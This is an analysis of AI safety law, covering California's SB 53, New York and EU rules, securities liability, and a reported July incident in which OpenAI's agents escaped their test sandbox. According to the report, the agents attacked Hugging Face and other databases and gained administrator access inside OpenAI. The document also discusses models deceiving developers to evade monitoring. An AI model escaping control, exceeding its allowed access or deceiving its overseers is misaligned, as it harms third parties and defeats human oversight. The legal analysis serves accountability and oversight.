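In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The company kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, so it matters which of the two documents the law covers.

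Gallagher thinks the legal framework is too easy to meet. If so, the company can be fined over its modest promises but can freely revise the ambitious ones. Readers also need both documents to know everything the company has promised.

Anthropic explained the division differently when it published the framework. It said the compliance document describes how it meets the law, while the voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements. A company that could be fined for violating any sentence of an experimental policy might well publish a more cautious one. OpenAI's critics used a sentence in its Preparedness Framework to accuse it of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, which gives other labs a reason to keep their legal commitments short.

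The separation may not protect Anthropic completely. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages such risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company knew it didn't have, Anthropic could be liable even if the policy isn't its legal framework.

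A lab that openly drops a voluntary promise makes no false statement, but if it materially changes its legally required framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics are therefore right that Anthropic can revise its voluntary policy with less legal risk. However, the company has a plausible reason for wanting this, and forcing it to merge the policy with the legal framework might only produce one weak document.

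### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute defines that term narrowly, so it may not cover the July attack, even though the attack sounds like such an incident.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | How it applies to the July attack |
|---|---|
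| Someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No sign of the scale the law describes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
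| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The exception for safety tests in California's AI law covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a prosecutor could argue that the exception doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

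But the prosecutor would also have to show that the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and a model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The prosecutor could more easily argue that there was a greater catastrophic risk, because the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable, though not certain, case that it didn't have to report the attack.

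Shortly before SB 53 passed, legislators narrowed its definition of an incident. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. This spares labs from reporting every minor failure, but it can also keep officials from hearing about near misses, which provide most of the lessons available before a catastrophe.

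Even a reportable incident might have stayed hidden from the public. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only combined, anonymous information, starting in January 2027. New York's first report of this kind is due in 2028, and Illinois' in 2029. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose the hack. The public learned of the July attack because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

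Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped. But New York's new oversight office may be able to close the gap, because it can add reporting requirements by regulation.

The European code is much broader than California's rules. Its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two, whether or not anyone is hurt. An attack on another company fits these criteria much more easily than California's. It remains unclear whether the European rules apply to a test inside a lab.

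### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

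According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that there were further attacks on code databases, public information sites and foreign government health databases, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

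Before the lawsuit, OpenAI said it had switched off safety filters to measure accurately how well its models could hack. It said the incident showed a need for better alignment, stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring. OpenAI thus accepted that its safeguards had fallen short, but that is not an admission that it misled anyone about them. The state will have to show what OpenAI told the public and that it was misleading.

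In the complaint, California also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial. California has the country's first frontier disclosure law, but it still needed its ordinary investigative powers to learn of them, in an investigation in which it issued subpoenas. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering largely with public information and redacted messages.

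Those older laws may also be more powerful. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation, so a million misled customers could in theory mean $2.5 billion. Under that law, a court can also order a company to change its conduct, as California is asking it to do, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a lab breaks its disclosure rules.

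### Europe's planned investigations

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

The companies may have a legal defence. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests. The argument seems stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the July attack but had already been released. If the defence succeeds, Europe's broad definition of an incident will be of little use for accidents inside labs.

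KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed failures of containment. Other labs may have had failures they haven't disclosed. If regulators investigate only the labs that come forward, a lab that finds a similar incident in its records has a reason to keep quiet, or to stop looking. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring every lab to report such events and treating labs that report promptly more leniently. The US aviation regulator similarly waives penalties for many inadvertent violations that pilots report within ten days.

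### Does liability make labs more accurate or more vague?

A lab can break SB 53 by publishing something false or by failing to follow its framework. If a lab wants to write that it monitors all internal use of its models but isn't sure this is true, the threat of a fine gives it a reason to check and to correct the sentence if it's wrong. But the same threat also gives labs a reason to keep their promises vague. A lab that is considering a promise to stop deployment whenever a model scores above 50 per cent on a test of dishonesty would be safer promising "appropriate measures", because nobody could easily show that it failed to take them.

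Liability should therefore make labs describe their past actions more accurately and their plans more vaguely. SB 53 reduces the risk for honest companies by not punishing false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It does less to prevent vague promises. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that the law sets no specific standards for the disclosures. California requires a framework that describes how a company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how it "handles" each, so New York's officials may find it easier to reject a vague framework.

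According to Carnegie, California still has to decide how much detail frameworks need as it implements the law. SB 53's requirement that labs justify material changes to their frameworks could also help. When xAI removed its numerical limit on lying in June 2026, it gave no explanation. If SB 53 covered xAI and the change was material, the company had 30 days to publish one. By early December, California had announced no penalty under SB 53, so labs have had little reason to expect one for giving a thin explanation or none.

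The record so far fits both predictions. Leading labs published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but they also weakened pledges and removed numbers from their thresholds. Competition and outdated tests alone could explain the weaker pledges, some of which came before SB 53 took effect.

California's case against OpenAI relies on the company's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, so lawyers at other labs will probably scrutinize words like "robust" and "strict". Deleting reassuring words that a lab can't support would improve its disclosures, even if it made them vaguer. But readers would be worse off if the lab also deleted the figures that would have let them judge for themselves.

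### What securities law adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so investors can now sue over what it publishes, whereas the state AI laws leave enforcement to an attorney general. Under American securities law, if the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public contains a materially false statement, people who bought the shares can claim their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

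The sums at stake in a stock offering are far larger than any fine under SB 53. The Associated Press put Anthropic's offering at about $81 billion. If a false statement in the registration statement caused the shares to fall 1 per cent below the offer price, buyers would lose about $810 million.

Later statements can also create liability, though investors then have to prove intent or recklessness. The statements don't have to appear in financial documents. In 1998 a federal appeals court allowed investors to argue that a drug company had misled them through advertisements in medical journals, because market analysts might rely on technical claims about a drug. By the same reasoning, a system card could mislead investors even though Anthropic wrote it for customers and researchers.

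Much of a risk report is opinion, such as Anthropic's judgement that a risk is "low". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A lab that told investors its monitoring was adequate, without mentioning that its own staff had found serious gaps, would be taking a considerable legal risk.

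In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can use the main antifraud rule to sue over an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Silence is therefore often safer than disclosure, and on its own the decision would encourage labs to cut voluntary disclosures. SB 53 partly counteracts this by requiring large labs to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Investors can then sue if those summaries mislead by leaving something out.

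Securities law can also produce bland documents. Companies protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, and readers can't tell from a warning that AI "could cause harm" whether the harm is a remote possibility or a problem that staff dealt with last week. Courts have sometimes allowed claims against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had happened, which should discourage the most misleading warnings.

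Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were listed long before Anthropic, but each has large businesses besides AI. A safety failure is more likely to matter to investors in a company that sells little besides AI. Even then, the legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A flaw in Anthropic's safeguards that could injure thousands of people might not meet that test if investors had no reason to expect it to affect the company's value.
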